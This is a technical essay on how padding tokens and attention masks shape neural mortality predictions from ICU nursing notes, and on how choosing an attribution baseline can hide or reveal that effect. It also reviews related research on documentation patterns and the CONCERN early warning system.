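However, the mask is a separate input and can be left out. Hugging Face's *Troubleshoot*, a guide to a popular library of transformer models, gives an example. A BERT classifier processes a single token, then the same token followed by five filler tokens with no mask. Its two outputs change from −0.1008 and −0.4061 to 0.1317 and −0.1683. Adding the mask restores the original values. The guide calls omitting the mask a "silent error" because the software still returns a normal-looking result. The omission does little harm in this example because both outputs rise by nearly the same amount. The probability of the first class depends on the gap between them, and it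 only falls from 57.6% to 57.4%.

The effects of a missing attention mask can be much worse. In a forum thread called *Hosted inference ignores attention mask resulting in wrong predictions*, a developer describes a text classifier that was more than 95% accurate in testing but seemed to return the same label every time on its hosting website. The developer reproduced the fault on their own computer by leaving out the mask. Another thread, *Do automatically generated attention masks ignore padding?*, reports that when BERT's code receives no mask, it creates one that marks every position as real. The library's tokenizer normally supplies a correct mask. According to Hugging Face, the model does not create a correct one itself because some models have no padding token and some users want the model to take padding into account.

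A working mask removes only the padding, and the network can still pick up the length of a text from the words themselves. *No Training Required* tested this by using a simple classifier to sort sentences into six length bands from each network's representation of the sentence alone. The classifier was right 80.6% of the time for a trained network that pooled only the real words, and 78.8% of the time for a recurrent network with random, untrained weights.

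### The intensive-care data

Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez drew their patients from MIMIC-III, a database that covers more than a decade of intensive care at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They kept first admissions that lasted more than 48 hours and had at least one free-text note, which gave 21,415 patients. Many lacked one or more types of note. Nursing notes were the most common type, so the final sample was the 16,970 patients with nursing notes of any length. Their median age was 67.

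The patients who died had longer notes:

| Words of nursing text | Survived (15,311) | Died (1,659) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 34 | 144 |
| First quartile | 711 | 890 |
| Median | 934 | 1,135 |
| Third quartile | 1,286 | 1,492 |
| Longest | 33,771 | 9,756 |

These figures have one entry per patient, and the sample text in the paper joins notes from several nursing shifts. "Note length" therefore seems to mean the total length of the nursing text about a patient from the first two days, which depends on how often the nurses wrote as well as how much they wrote each time. Many survivors had more text than the typical patient who died, and the longest record belonged to a survivor.

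Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez deliberately kept the text preparation simple. They removed stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") and kept the 100,000 most frequent remaining words. They then cut longer texts to their last 500 words and added filler to the beginning of shorter ones to reach the same length.

Truncation removes most of the difference in length between the two groups. Texts of 501 and 33,771 words both reach the network as 500 words without padding, so the amount of padding distinguishes patients only when their texts are shorter than 500 words. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez do not report how many texts were that short, or whether they measured the lengths in the table before or after removing stopwords. If they measured them afterwards, fewer than a quarter of the patients in either group had any padding, because both first quartiles are above 500. If they measured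 them before, a survivor at the first quartile had padding only if stopwords made up more than 30% of the text, compared with 44% for a patient at the first quartile of those who died. Half of the survivors would have had padding only if stopwords made up about 46% or more of their notes, which seems high for nursing shorthand. Padding was probably present in a minority of the texts, and more often in those of survivors.

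### The network and its accuracy

The network represents each word by an embedding of ten numbers. It applies 32 convolutional filters, each covering five words at a time, then max pooling over groups of three neighbouring outputs rather than over the whole text. Because the groups overlap, the pooling hardly shortens the sequence. A dense layer of 50 units follows, and then a final unit that gives the probability of death. The dense layer has separate weights for positions all along the text, so its output can depend on how much padding there is. The paper mentions no padding mask.

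| Model | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Nursing text, first 48 hours | 0.863 |
| Convolutional network | Nursing text, first 24 hours | 0.816 |
| LSTM | Nursing text, up to 1,000 words | 0.784 |
| SAPS-II, a standard risk score | Clinical data, first 24 hours | 0.745 |
| *ISeeU*, the earlier network | Physiological measurements, first 48 hours | 0.874 |

At a threshold of 50%, the main network correctly identified 72% of the patients who died and 83% of those who survived. Because survivors far outnumbered deaths, these rates imply that about two-thirds of the patients it flagged as likely to die survived. Its accuracy was still close to that of models that use measured vital signs, even though it used notes full of misspellings and abbreviations.

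Comparing the LSTM with the convolutional network cannot isolate the effect of padding, because the two models also differed in their length limits, sizes and safeguards against overfitting. An LSTM with a mask could not have used the padding, which could explain the LSTM's lower score, but Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez do not mention whether theirs had a mask.

All these figures for the text models come from cross-validation, in which the researchers divided the patients into five parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other four. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez list the lack of a separate test set and the reliance on a single hospital among the study's limitations. Both matter for padding because the patients in every part came from the same hospital, so a link between short notes and survival that was specific to its nurses would have helped the network in testing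 as well as in training.

### The scores for the filler

Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez examined the filler because they suspected that note length might play a part. They had noticed that length differed between the two groups, and a Mann–Whitney test, which compares how the values in two groups rank against each other, confirmed that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. They then collected the filler tokens' attributions, which were calculated by DeepLIFT with the average embedding as the baseline. Because filler differs from the average, it could receive a nonzero score. A histogram of the scores showed that most filler tokens counted as evidence of survival.

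One would expect this from a network that had learned to link short notes with survival. It is good evidence that the filler affected the output and usually lowered the predicted risk. The histogram doesn't show how large the effect was for each patient, because it counts tokens, so someone with 400 filler tokens appears in it 400 times. The paper also doesn't add up the scores for each patient. Those totals could be large even if every score were tiny, since 300 scores of −0.005 add up to −1.5, which is probably larger in magnitude than the score of most individual words.

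A negative score for filler can also have more than one cause. The network may have learned to associate filler with lower risk. Or ordinary words may raise the predicted risk slightly on average, so that filler, which adds nothing, scores below the average embedding. Patients with short notes get lower predictions in both cases, but the network has learned something about filler itself only in the first.

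The study does not establish how much the padding mattered. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez did not retrain the network with a mask, compare it with a model given only the length of each note, or measure how much accuracy fell when the padding was removed. Without the padding, the AUROC of 0.863 might have dropped noticeably or hardly changed. If most of the texts had no padding, it cannot have helped the network rank those patients against one another, though it could still have affected how the rest were ranked.

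### A useful signal or an unsound reason?

Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez view the result favourably, as showing that deep networks can use metadata such as note length, which older risk scores cannot. They compare it to research on missing measurements. Staff measure some things more often when a patient is very ill, so the pattern of gaps in a record is a clue to the patient's condition, and networks that use the pattern predict better. Nurses may likewise write more about patients who are deteriorating.

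The comparison is reasonable, but it makes another claim in the same paper hard to accept. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez argue that their visualisations let clinicians compare the parts of a note the network relies on with what they would expect, and so be "certain that the reasons behind the predictions are sound" and do not reflect statistical artefacts. Yet the attributions showed the network responding to filler tokens that their own software had inserted. The visualisations print these tokens as asterisks, and a clinician has no medical expectation to compare with a row of them. Even if note length is a real sign of illness, the evidence for that has to come from outside the visualisations.

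Caicedo-Torres's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning Architectures for Mortality Prediction Inside the Intensive Care Unit*, states the aim more cautiously, presenting insight into predictions as crucial for making sure that models learn relevant features instead of spurious correlations. The attribution to padding served that aim by exposing something that needed checking.

Some words in the paper's examples also have scores that make little sense. "Clots" seemed to have the wrong score in "numerous large clots suctioned", as did "pt" (patient) in a phrase about keeping the family informed. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez suggest that these scores may be statistical flukes. Other scores, such as the one counting "melena" toward survival, look odd only because the paper's word clouds leave out the surrounding words.

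Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez smoothed the scores to make the coloured notes easier to read, which made the colouring more plausible but less faithful to the underlying calculation. Each word's displayed score combines 40% of its own score, 20% of each neighbour's and 10% of the score of each word two places away. In the "denies pain" example, where the Shapley values are −0.9 and +1.1, smoothing would change them to −0.14 and +0.26 if the surrounding words had scores of zero. The total would still be 0.2, but it would be spread over six words, four of which contributed nothing to the prediction.

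Smoothing could also hide part of the padding effect. If the filter runs over the whole input, the two filler tokens before the first real word of a short note contribute 30% of the weight in that word's displayed score. Some of the filler's evidence for survival would then appear as colour on a medical word.

Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez published a journal version in *Expert Systems with Applications* in 2022. Its abstract reports the same AUROC, 0.8629, and mentions neither padding nor note length. The reference list adds work on BERT and on methods for data in which one outcome is rare.

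### Padding in current models

*Explainable multimodal deep learning models for variable-length sequences in critically ill patients*, published in 2026, calls it an open challenge to explain models that combine notes with other records, particularly when the records vary in length.

Developers normally train language models with a mask that hides padding, so the models have little opportunity to learn a shortcut from it. They are still vulnerable if someone runs them without the mask, because they then process padding as input, which their training did not prepare them for.

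Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, created this situation on purpose. They put between 1 and 128 filler tokens in front of each prompt to ten Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and set the mask to mark the filler as real input. They then compared the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, with and without the filler. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and averaged it over all layers and 128 prompts. Similarity fell sharply in both versions of Llama 2 and two of the smallest Qwen models. The other six models changed much less.

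Answer quality followed a similar pattern. Himelstein and colleagues compared answers to 128 questions with reference answers by shared words and similarity of meaning. With four or more filler tokens, quality dropped drastically in both Llama 2 models and the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two other Qwen models also got much worse, while the Gemma models stayed about as good and sometimes improved. Asked whether it was human, the smaller Llama 2 model replied sensibly with up to four filler tokens, gave an empty answer with eight, and produced strings of unrelated words and symbols with sixteen or more.

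A user would notice a failure like that immediately. There was no such sign in the intensive-care study, because the network was trained on data that contained filler and learned to use it while still predicting accurately. Unmasked filler is therefore easiest to overlook when it has been present since the start of training.

A mask can also fail to cover the whole network. Some recent designs combine attention with state-space layers, which read a text in order and update a running state, much as an LSTM does. This reduces the computation needed for long texts. Kim and Park (2026), in *MaBERT*, combined transformer layers with a type of state-space layer called Mamba. The usual attention mask protects only the transformer layers. In the Mamba layers, filler still updates the state, which distorts the representations of real words. Putting the filler at the end does not fully solve this,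 because each Mamba layer also mixes neighbouring positions. The representations of the last real words can therefore be affected by the filler, and the next transformer layer may spread that effect through the whole text.

To block the padding, Kim and Park set its positions to zero before the state-space calculation and again at the end of the layer, because other parts of the layer can make them non-zero again. Finally, the network condenses the text into a single list of numbers using a weighted average, with the same kind of mask as in attention.

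Masking the state-space layers improved the average score on each of eight standard language tasks, both in the full network and in a version that replaced the final weighted average with the representation of one special token. The typical gain was about 0.02 on scales where 1 is perfect, and many gains were smaller than the variation between training runs. The tasks used single sentences and short pairs of texts, not clinical notes, where the amount of padding can vary far more.

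Kim and Park also added increasing amounts of filler to a text while keeping its words fixed. Without masking in the state-space layers, the network's representation of the text drifted further from the original as filler was added. When they masked the filler both before the state-space calculation and at the end of the layer, the representation barely changed. Masking only at the end worked better than masking only before the calculation, so stopping filler from reaching the layers above was the more important step.

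## How does the choice of baseline hide padding or shift its effect onto words?

If a network has learned to count filler, the baseline determines whether its attributions show it. For the same network and note, one baseline can give filler a clear negative score while another gives it exactly zero.

For example, an invented model takes four tokens and calculates the log-odds of death by adding each token's effect to −2. The word "intubated" (on a breathing tube) adds 1, "stable" subtracts 0.5, each padding token subtracts 0.5, and all other words add nothing. A nurse writes "intubated stable", which the software pads to "intubated stable PAD PAD". The output is −2 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −2.5, a risk of about 7.6%.

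Because the effects are additive, the order in which tokens are introduced makes no difference. A token's Shapley value is its own effect minus the effect of whatever replaces it.

| What replaces an absent token | Output at the baseline | "intubated" | "stable" | Each padding token | Sum of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | −4 | +1.5 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| A neutral mask token, worth 0 | −2 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
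| The average embedding, worth −0.2 | −2.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| The neutral mask, for words only; the padding stays | −3 | +1 | −0.5 | no score | +0.5 |

In every row, the baseline output plus the sum of the attributions is −2.5, so all four satisfy the efficiency property.

With padding as the baseline, "intubated" gets 1.5 because it adds 1 and replaces a padding token that would have subtracted 0.5. "Stable" gets zero because it lowers the risk as much as the padding token it replaces. The padding also gets zero. A clinician would conclude from these scores that "stable" and the padding have no effect on the prediction, although each lowers the predicted risk.

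The neutral mask recovers the effects built into the model, but only because the example includes a token worth exactly zero. The average embedding gives padding a score with the right sign but too small a size. If Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez had used padding as the baseline instead of the average embedding, every padding token would have scored exactly zero, and their histogram could not have linked padding to survival.

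When the padding stays in place, the words get the same scores as with the neutral mask, and the padding's total effect of −1 is included in the baseline output, which falls from −2 to −3. A chart that colours only the words does not show this effect.

All four sets of scores are correct, but they compare the note with different things. The padding baseline compares it with an empty note, which is reasonable because writing a word in this model removes a filler token. The neutral mask compares it with four positions that carry no information, and the average embedding compares it with four typical tokens. Keeping the padding fixed measures only how much each word contributed, given that the nurse wrote two.

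The differences matter more when someone compares two patients. Suppose another nurse writes "intubated stable seen today". The last two words add nothing to the output themselves, but they leave no room for padding, so the output rises to −1.5, a risk of about 18%. With padding as the baseline, "seen" and "today" each score +0.5 and look like evidence that the patient will die. With the neutral mask, they score zero, and the difference between the patients appears in the first patient's padding scores. With fixed padding, "intubated" and "stable" have the same scores in both notes, and only the baseline output differs (−3 for the first note and −2 for the second).

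The shift would be harder to notice in a real note. In the earlier example of a network with 500 positions, each filler token lowered the log-odds by 0.005. A padding baseline would add 0.005 to the score of every real word. That is too little to see on a chart, but it adds up to 2 over a 400-word note.

### An input that equals its baseline scores zero

The zeros for padding follow from a general rule that holds for any model, however complicated. In the version of Shapley values used here, $v(S)$ is the model's output $f$ when the tokens in $S$ keep their actual values and all the others take their baseline values. If token $i$ is the same in the note and in the baseline, adding it to $S$ leaves the input unchanged:

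$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = f(\text{input}) - f(\text{same input}) = 0$$

The token's marginal contribution is zero for every $S$, so its Shapley value, a weighted average of these contributions, is also zero. The choice of baseline makes the token a null player for any network, so its score contains no information about how the network treats it.

The rule also applies to DeepLIFT, which multiplies each input's difference from the baseline by a multiplier, and to integrated gradients, the method behind much of the research on baselines for text. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as

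$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network, $x$ is the list of numbers in the note's embeddings, and $x'$ is the corresponding list for the baseline. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the note. The integral averages the gradient along this line, and the factor in front is zero wherever the note and the baseline have the same value. A token's attribution is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding.

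Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide the difference between the model's output for the note and its output for the baseline among the tokens. Shapley values are computed by switching tokens on one at a time and averaging the resulting changes in output over all orders, whereas integrated gradients are computed by changing all the tokens together gradually along one path. Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients correspond to Aumann–Shapley, a rule economists use to share a project's cost.

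The two methods agree when the inputs' effects add up, so the table above holds for both. They can disagree when inputs interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole change to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values split the change equally between the two numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. GradientSHAP estimates an average of integrated gradients over many baselines.

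Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline for which the network's output is close to zero, so that the attributions can be read as dividing up the prediction itself. They add that this is not the only requirement. Their definition uses outputs between 0 and 1. On that scale, the model in the example predicts a risk of 1.8% for the padding baseline, 5.7% for the average embedding and 11.9% for the neutral mask. The padding baseline comes closest to zero because padding lowers this model's predicted risk of death, so the recommendation on its own would favour the baseline that hides padding's effect.

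### The search for a neutral token

It is easy to test whether padding is neutral for a particular network by running the network on an input that contains only padding. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) did this in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, and also tested inputs that contained only the mask token. The paper's method is a variant of integrated gradients whose path passes close to real words instead of following a straight line.

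| Number of tokens | Output for mask tokens only | Output for padding only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.12 | 1.05 |

The model's output on padding alone was never close to neutral, and it changed with length even though the input contained no words. For a text of 100 tokens, the attributions add up to 1.05 less with the padding baseline than with the mask baseline. The difference is only about 0.01 per token, but it lowers the total whatever words the text contains. At one token, the mask was hardly closer to neutral than padding, so a baseline token can be nearly neutral in a long text but not in a short one.

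Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that training may have altered the padding embedding, so they recommend the mask token as the baseline. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, had already recommended it for nearly the opposite reason. He argues that the padding embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to a real word's embedding. With padding as the baseline, that word would seem unimportant. The mask token is trained as a stand-in for randomly chosen words, so its embedding should ideally be about equally close to every word.

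Enguehard tested three BERT-family networks on three sets of film reviews. Using the mask token instead of padding as the baseline greatly improved integrated gradients. An earlier variant of the method had outperformed plain integrated gradients in previous work, but this advantage disappeared with the mask token, so the choice of token had affected which method looked better.

His own method changes one word at a time and keeps the rest of the text intact. It worked about equally well with either token, perhaps because one odd token in a normal sentence disturbs the network less than a whole row of them. However, its scores don't add up to the difference between the prediction and the output for one common baseline, so readers can't check for a padding effect by looking at a single baseline output.

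In a later comparison, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. They studied a network that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning a focus on pursuing goals. For the baseline, they replaced the words with zeros, mask tokens, padding or the average embedding. They then checked whether removing the highest-scoring words changed the output a lot, and whether keeping only those words changed it little. The mask token did worst in both tests and the other three did about equally well, though the differences were small overall. They chose zeros, mainly because zeros usually gave the lowest baseline output.

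One possible reason for the disagreement is that such tests also need a way to remove words, and a baseline may do better when it represents a missing word the same way the test does. The networks and tasks also differed, so the results don't establish that any one token is best for text in general. Many language models that generate text have no mask token, and for those Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest zeros or padding.

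Aghababaei and colleagues also kept any padding, along with the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, in all four baselines so that these tokens would score zero. For padding, this choice matters more than the choice of replacement token. It matches the fixed-padding row in the worked example, and it is a sensible way to keep technical tokens out of an explanation when a working padding mask has already removed their influence. If the network does respond to padding, the effect becomes part of the baseline output. The tests would not reveal it, since they remove words in order of their scores and padding always scores zero.

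### Why zero is not always "nothing"

A network can turn a list of zeros into something else, so zeros may not represent an absent token, even though they look like the natural choice. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) found this in *What You Read is What You Classify* with a network that classifies DNA sequences, which it processes as tokens in the same way as text. To explain its classifications, they trained a second network to hide the tokens that the classifier doesn't need, by multiplying their embeddings by numbers close to zero. This method uses neither Shapley values nor integrated gradients.

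For masking to work as a baseline, a fully hidden sequence should give every class about the same probability. At first it did not, because the classifier averages the final representations of the tokens, and hidden tokens still contributed to that average. The layers in between can produce non-zero outputs from an input of zeros, so Berman and colleagues had to apply the mask again just before the averaging. They did not need this step for classifiers that use only the first token's representation. The averaging classifier already left out padding, so hiding real tokens was a separate problem from hiding padding.

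Zero can also be the code for a real category. In *Exploratory deep-learning-driven early risk stratification of significant neurological injury*, Tang, McGetrick and colleagues (2026) predicted brain injury in 43 children on machines that do the work of the heart and lungs. They coded diagnosis from 0 to 4, with 0 for cardiac arrest. A baseline of zeros would therefore have represented a child with cardiac arrest, and that diagnosis would always have scored zero because a feature that matches its baseline gets a Shapley value of zero.

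Tang and colleagues avoided this by using DeepSHAP with 64 real samples as baselines. Cardiac arrest then had the highest average score of the five diagnoses, +0.409, while sepsis had −0.120. With a zero baseline, cardiac arrest would have seemed to have no effect and sepsis to be strongly protective. The study is small and does not involve text, but padding tokens are also usually numbered 0, so software that fills a baseline with zeros may be filling it with padding.

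When the baselines are real notes, the score for padding depends on how much the nurses wrote about other patients. Suppose that 80% of the reference notes in the four-token example have padding in the third position and the rest have a neutral word there. The padding in the patient's note then differs from the baseline only 20% of the time, so it scores 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1. If only 20% of the reference notes have padding there, it scores 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4, even though the network and the patient's note are the same.

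### What SHAP's text masker does

SHAP's text masker hides words by replacing them with the tokenizer's mask token, or with "…" if the tokenizer has none. It produces one masked version of the text and does not average over other texts. The "base value" on a text chart is therefore the model's output when all the words are hidden, as SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* explains, and not the average prediction over many patients.

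In the documentation's examples, the masker works on the text before the model's own code adds padding. Padding is therefore not a player and gets no attribution, so any effect it has must appear in the base value or in the words' scores.

SHAP's *text plot* unintentionally shows how padding can change the base value. Its example explains a sentiment model for film reviews and pads every review to 500 tokens without passing an attention mask, so the network processes the padding as ordinary input. Three of the reviews shown have roughly 150 to 200 tokens, and their base values are all close to −2.2. The fourth has about 550 tokens, so it has no padding, and its base value is −0.7. These values mean that when all the words are hidden, the network gives the three shorter reviews about a 10% chance of being positive and the longest one about 33%. With the words hidden, the inputs differ only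 in their numbers of mask and padding tokens, so the difference of about 1.4 in log-odds comes from length, and the plot doesn't attribute it to any of the coloured words.

The code in *Using custom functions and tokenizers* includes an attention mask. Its three texts range from 4 to 21 words but have the same base value, −1.84234. The mask helps explain this by removing the influence of padding, but the exact match also suggests that the three texts became identical once their words were hidden.

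That can happen because the masker can optionally replace a whole run of hidden words with a single mask token. This shortens the text, so a model that pads its input will add more padding. In the four-token example, hiding both words would leave one mask token and three padding tokens, and the output would be −3.5. The two words would then score +1.25 and −0.25, halfway between their scores with the padding baseline and with fixed padding. Part of the padding's effect has moved onto the words, even though padding is neither the replacement token nor a player.

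SHAP's *Explaining a Question Answering Transformers Model* advises masking with the model's own tokenizer, which keeps the number of tokens the same, because a question-answering model's output depends on the length of its input. This prevents the extra padding but leaves the effect of the original padding in the base value. Anyone explaining a padded model should therefore compare base values between short and long notes as well as looking at the words.

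### The case for baseline Shapley values

The worked example uses baseline Shapley throughout, the version of Shapley values with one fixed reference input. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) make a careful case for using it on text, with examples from finance. They argue that if a method gives the expected answer where experts know what to expect, people can have more confidence in it where experts don't know.

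Chen and Guo turn such expectations into mathematical conditions. One requires that a word's attribution not be negative if replacing the baseline word with the actual word never lowers the output, whatever the rest of the text. Another requires that a word with a more positive effect in every context get a higher score. They prove that baseline Shapley values meet these conditions. They prefer these values to integrated gradients because text consists of separate words, and the points between two embeddings may not preserve the relations between the words.

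In one example, a sentiment model gives a sentence about a company's strong earnings this quarter a score of 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. The baseline, a hand-written neutral sentence about the company reporting its financial statement for this year, scores −0.04. The attributions are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". The opening words are the same in both sentences, so they get attributions of zero, which is harmless here because they don't indicate how the company is doing.

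The proofs take the baseline as given, so they cannot show that it is a good one. In the four-token model, replacing padding with "seen" raises the output by 0.5 whatever the other tokens are. The condition therefore requires "seen" to score at least zero. With the padding baseline it scores +0.5, which satisfies the condition but still counts a word with no medical content as evidence of death.

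For long documents, Chen and Guo consider two baselines, an empty text and the previous year's version of the same document. They regard both as valid, the first for explaining the overall score and the second for explaining what has changed. In their experiments, a large language model rates the risks described in companies' annual reports, and padding does not come up. But for a network that includes padding in its calculations, an empty note is a row of padding, so the empty baseline would have the same effects as the padding baseline.

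Using an earlier note as the baseline could make the effect of padding visible. Suppose yesterday's note was "intubated stable seen", followed by one padding token, and today's is "intubated stable", followed by two. The model's output has fallen from −2 to −2.5. "Intubated", "stable" and the last padding token are the same in both notes, so they score zero. The whole change of −0.5 goes to the padding token that replaced "seen", which shows that the predicted risk fell only because the nurse wrote one fewer word.

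## Is note length a clinical signal or an artefact?

A nurse may write little about a patient because there is nothing to worry about, or because the shift was too busy. A network that counts padding lowers the predicted risk by the same amount in both cases. Whether it should do so depends on why notes differ in length.

Padding, note length and clinical worry are easy to confuse because they tend to change together. The amount of padding depends partly on a software setting. For example, a 300-word text gets 200 filler tokens if the limit is 500 words and 700 if it is 1,000. Note length is a property of the record and doesn't depend on the model. Worry is a nurse's judgement that something is wrong. It is the only one of the three that responds directly to the patient's condition, but the record usually contains no direct measure of it.

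### From the patient's condition to the padding

Note length could be a clinical signal because a patient's decline can lead to longer notes. A nurse who notices a patient getting worse becomes concerned, checks the patient more often and writes down more of what she finds. The software then adds less padding to the longer text, and the network predicts a higher risk.

Many things besides the patient's condition affect note length. A nurse with too many patients may be worried about one but have no time to write. If understaffed wards also have the sickest patients, short notes could even become a sign of danger. Templates add the same headings to every note, however ill the patient is, and copying adds text about an earlier day. Where payment or legal protection depends on the written record, staff have a reason to write more whatever the patient's condition.

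Illness can also lengthen a note even when no one has become more worried, because staff have to describe procedures and conversations with families. If some of those conversations are about ending treatment, long notes will predict death partly because they record a decision that leads to it.

Note length also depends on length of stay, since patients who stay longer accumulate more text. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez largely avoided this problem by using the first 48 hours for every patient, so the longer notes of the patients who died in their data need another explanation. It is plausible that clinicians wrote more about patients who worried them, but we cannot separate this from other explanations using their data.

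### What gaps and timing reveal

There is good evidence that the way staff keep records contains information about patients. Much of this evidence concerns informative missingness, where whether a measurement is missing depends on the patient's condition or on what staff think of it.

Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, predicted 128 diagnoses from records of 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles. The records covered 13 variables, such as heart rate and blood glucose, arranged in hourly steps. When a variable had no reading for an hour, they filled the gap with a zero. In some models, they also added an indicator of whether each value was missing or measured. They trained other models on the indicators alone, which show which variables staff measured and when, but not the results.

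| Model | Measurements only | Measurements and indicators | Indicators only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.692 |
| Simple neural network | 0.750 | 0.771 | 0.732 |
| LSTM | 0.813 | 0.825 | 0.783 |

The numbers are AUROCs, calculated for each diagnosis and then averaged. An LSTM that had no access to any measured value still did better than logistic regression with all of them. But adding the indicators to the measurements raised the LSTM's score by only 0.012, so most of what the gaps revealed was already available from the values. (Lipton and colleagues emphasise a different average, which rises from 0.866 to 0.873. On that scale, simply predicting how common each diagnosis is scores 0.713, so the figures look more impressive than they are.)

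The gaps were more predictive for some diagnoses than for others. For children with kidney failure on dialysis, the indicators alone reached 0.904 and the measurements alone 0.855, though the test set probably included only about 25 such children. For seizure disorders, the indicators reached 0.643 and the measurements 0.761.

Logistic regression gained least, and the reason is instructive. In a linear model, an input $x_i$ with weight $w_i$ adds $w_i x_i$ to the sum, and an indicator with weight $\theta_i$ adds $\theta_i$ when the value is missing. The effect of a gap is therefore the same as the effect of one particular reading:

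$$\theta_i = w_i x_i^* \quad\text{where}\quad x_i^* = \theta_i / w_i$$

A linear model with a missing-data indicator gives every patient with no recorded heart rate the same substitute value. Lipton and colleagues point out that a recurrent network can do better because it can take the context into account. One child's heart rate may be missing because the child has gone for a walk, and another's because of an emergency. Padding that adds a fixed amount per token has the same weakness as the linear indicator, since it treats every short note alike.

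The LSTM also did slightly better when gaps were filled with zeros rather than the last known value, even without indicators. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it had learned to recognise exact zeros as missing readings. If so, it learned to detect an unlabelled filler value, much as a convolutional network can learn to detect padding.

The timing of a test can be informative too. In *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018), Agniel, Kohane and Weber examined 272 common laboratory tests for all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the tests (86%), having the test ordered was associated with the odds of surviving three years, whatever the result. With so many patients, even a weak association would be statistically significant, so their second comparison is more informative. They predicted survival from the hour, weekday and frequency of the orders,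 and separately from the results. Predictions from timing were more accurate for 118 of 174 tests (68%).

Hospital routine explains much of this. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, staff usually collect blood and urine early in the morning so that the results are ready for the ward round. A sample taken at another hour is more likely to come from a patient whose symptoms caused concern. The same review describes how researchers attributed a 24-hour cycle in the blood glucose of critically ill patients to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of the sicker patients.

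Sicker patients also have more data in their records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care, using the scale anaesthetists use to grade patients' health before surgery. Patients in class IV had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in class I, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many.

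These studies make it plausible that note length carries a signal, but none of them measured it. A laboratory order is a decision somebody made about a particular patient at a particular time, whereas an extra hundred words in a note may not reflect any such decision.

### CONCERN, a warning system built on nurses' behaviour

The best evidence that documentation patterns can help patients comes from CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses), an early warning system that alerts hospital staff to patients who may be about to deteriorate. Most such systems use vital signs and laboratory results, which may become abnormal only when a patient is already in trouble, whereas CONCERN mainly uses what nurses do before then.

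*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) lists the inputs to the second version of the model. Fifteen describe actions over the previous 12 hours, such as measuring the heart rate, commenting on an oxygen reading, withholding a scheduled drug or writing a note. Each is split by whether the action happened at a usual or unusual time, which makes 30 inputs. Another 21 cover topics in the nursing notes, including chest pain, abnormal mental state and general concern, and four describe the time. The heart-rate input is based on the number of measurements, not the heart rate itself. Similarly, writing a note is an input, but the number of words in the note is not listed.

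Each of these inputs had a clinical reason. Respiratory rate is the only vital sign that hospital staff measure by hand in patients who are not on a ventilator, so an extra reading takes deliberate effort. Nurses explained that a comment on an oxygen reading often means they repeatedly have to increase the patient's oxygen to keep the reading normal. The reading then looks reassuring while the patient is getting worse, so the comment is better evidence.

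The team chose and defined the model's inputs before the trial. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes how they began with earlier research on how often nurses record vital signs and comments, added actions that experts regarded as signs of concern, and used machine learning to set the weights. They revised the inputs over several years as results came in, so the definitions preceded the trial but not all of the data. Still, because the inputs were explicitly defined, nobody needed an attribution chart to find out that the model depended on record-keeping. A doctor who clicks on a patient's score sees the named factors behind it and can open the corresponding entries in the patient's record.

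CONCERN's developers often say that it predicts deterioration 42 hours earlier than other systems. The figure comes from comparing likelihoods in past records, where a high CONCERN score was about as informative about an event 48 hours later as a high score on two standard vital-sign scales was about an event 6 hours later. The figure does not mean that staff get a warning 42 hours sooner for each patient.

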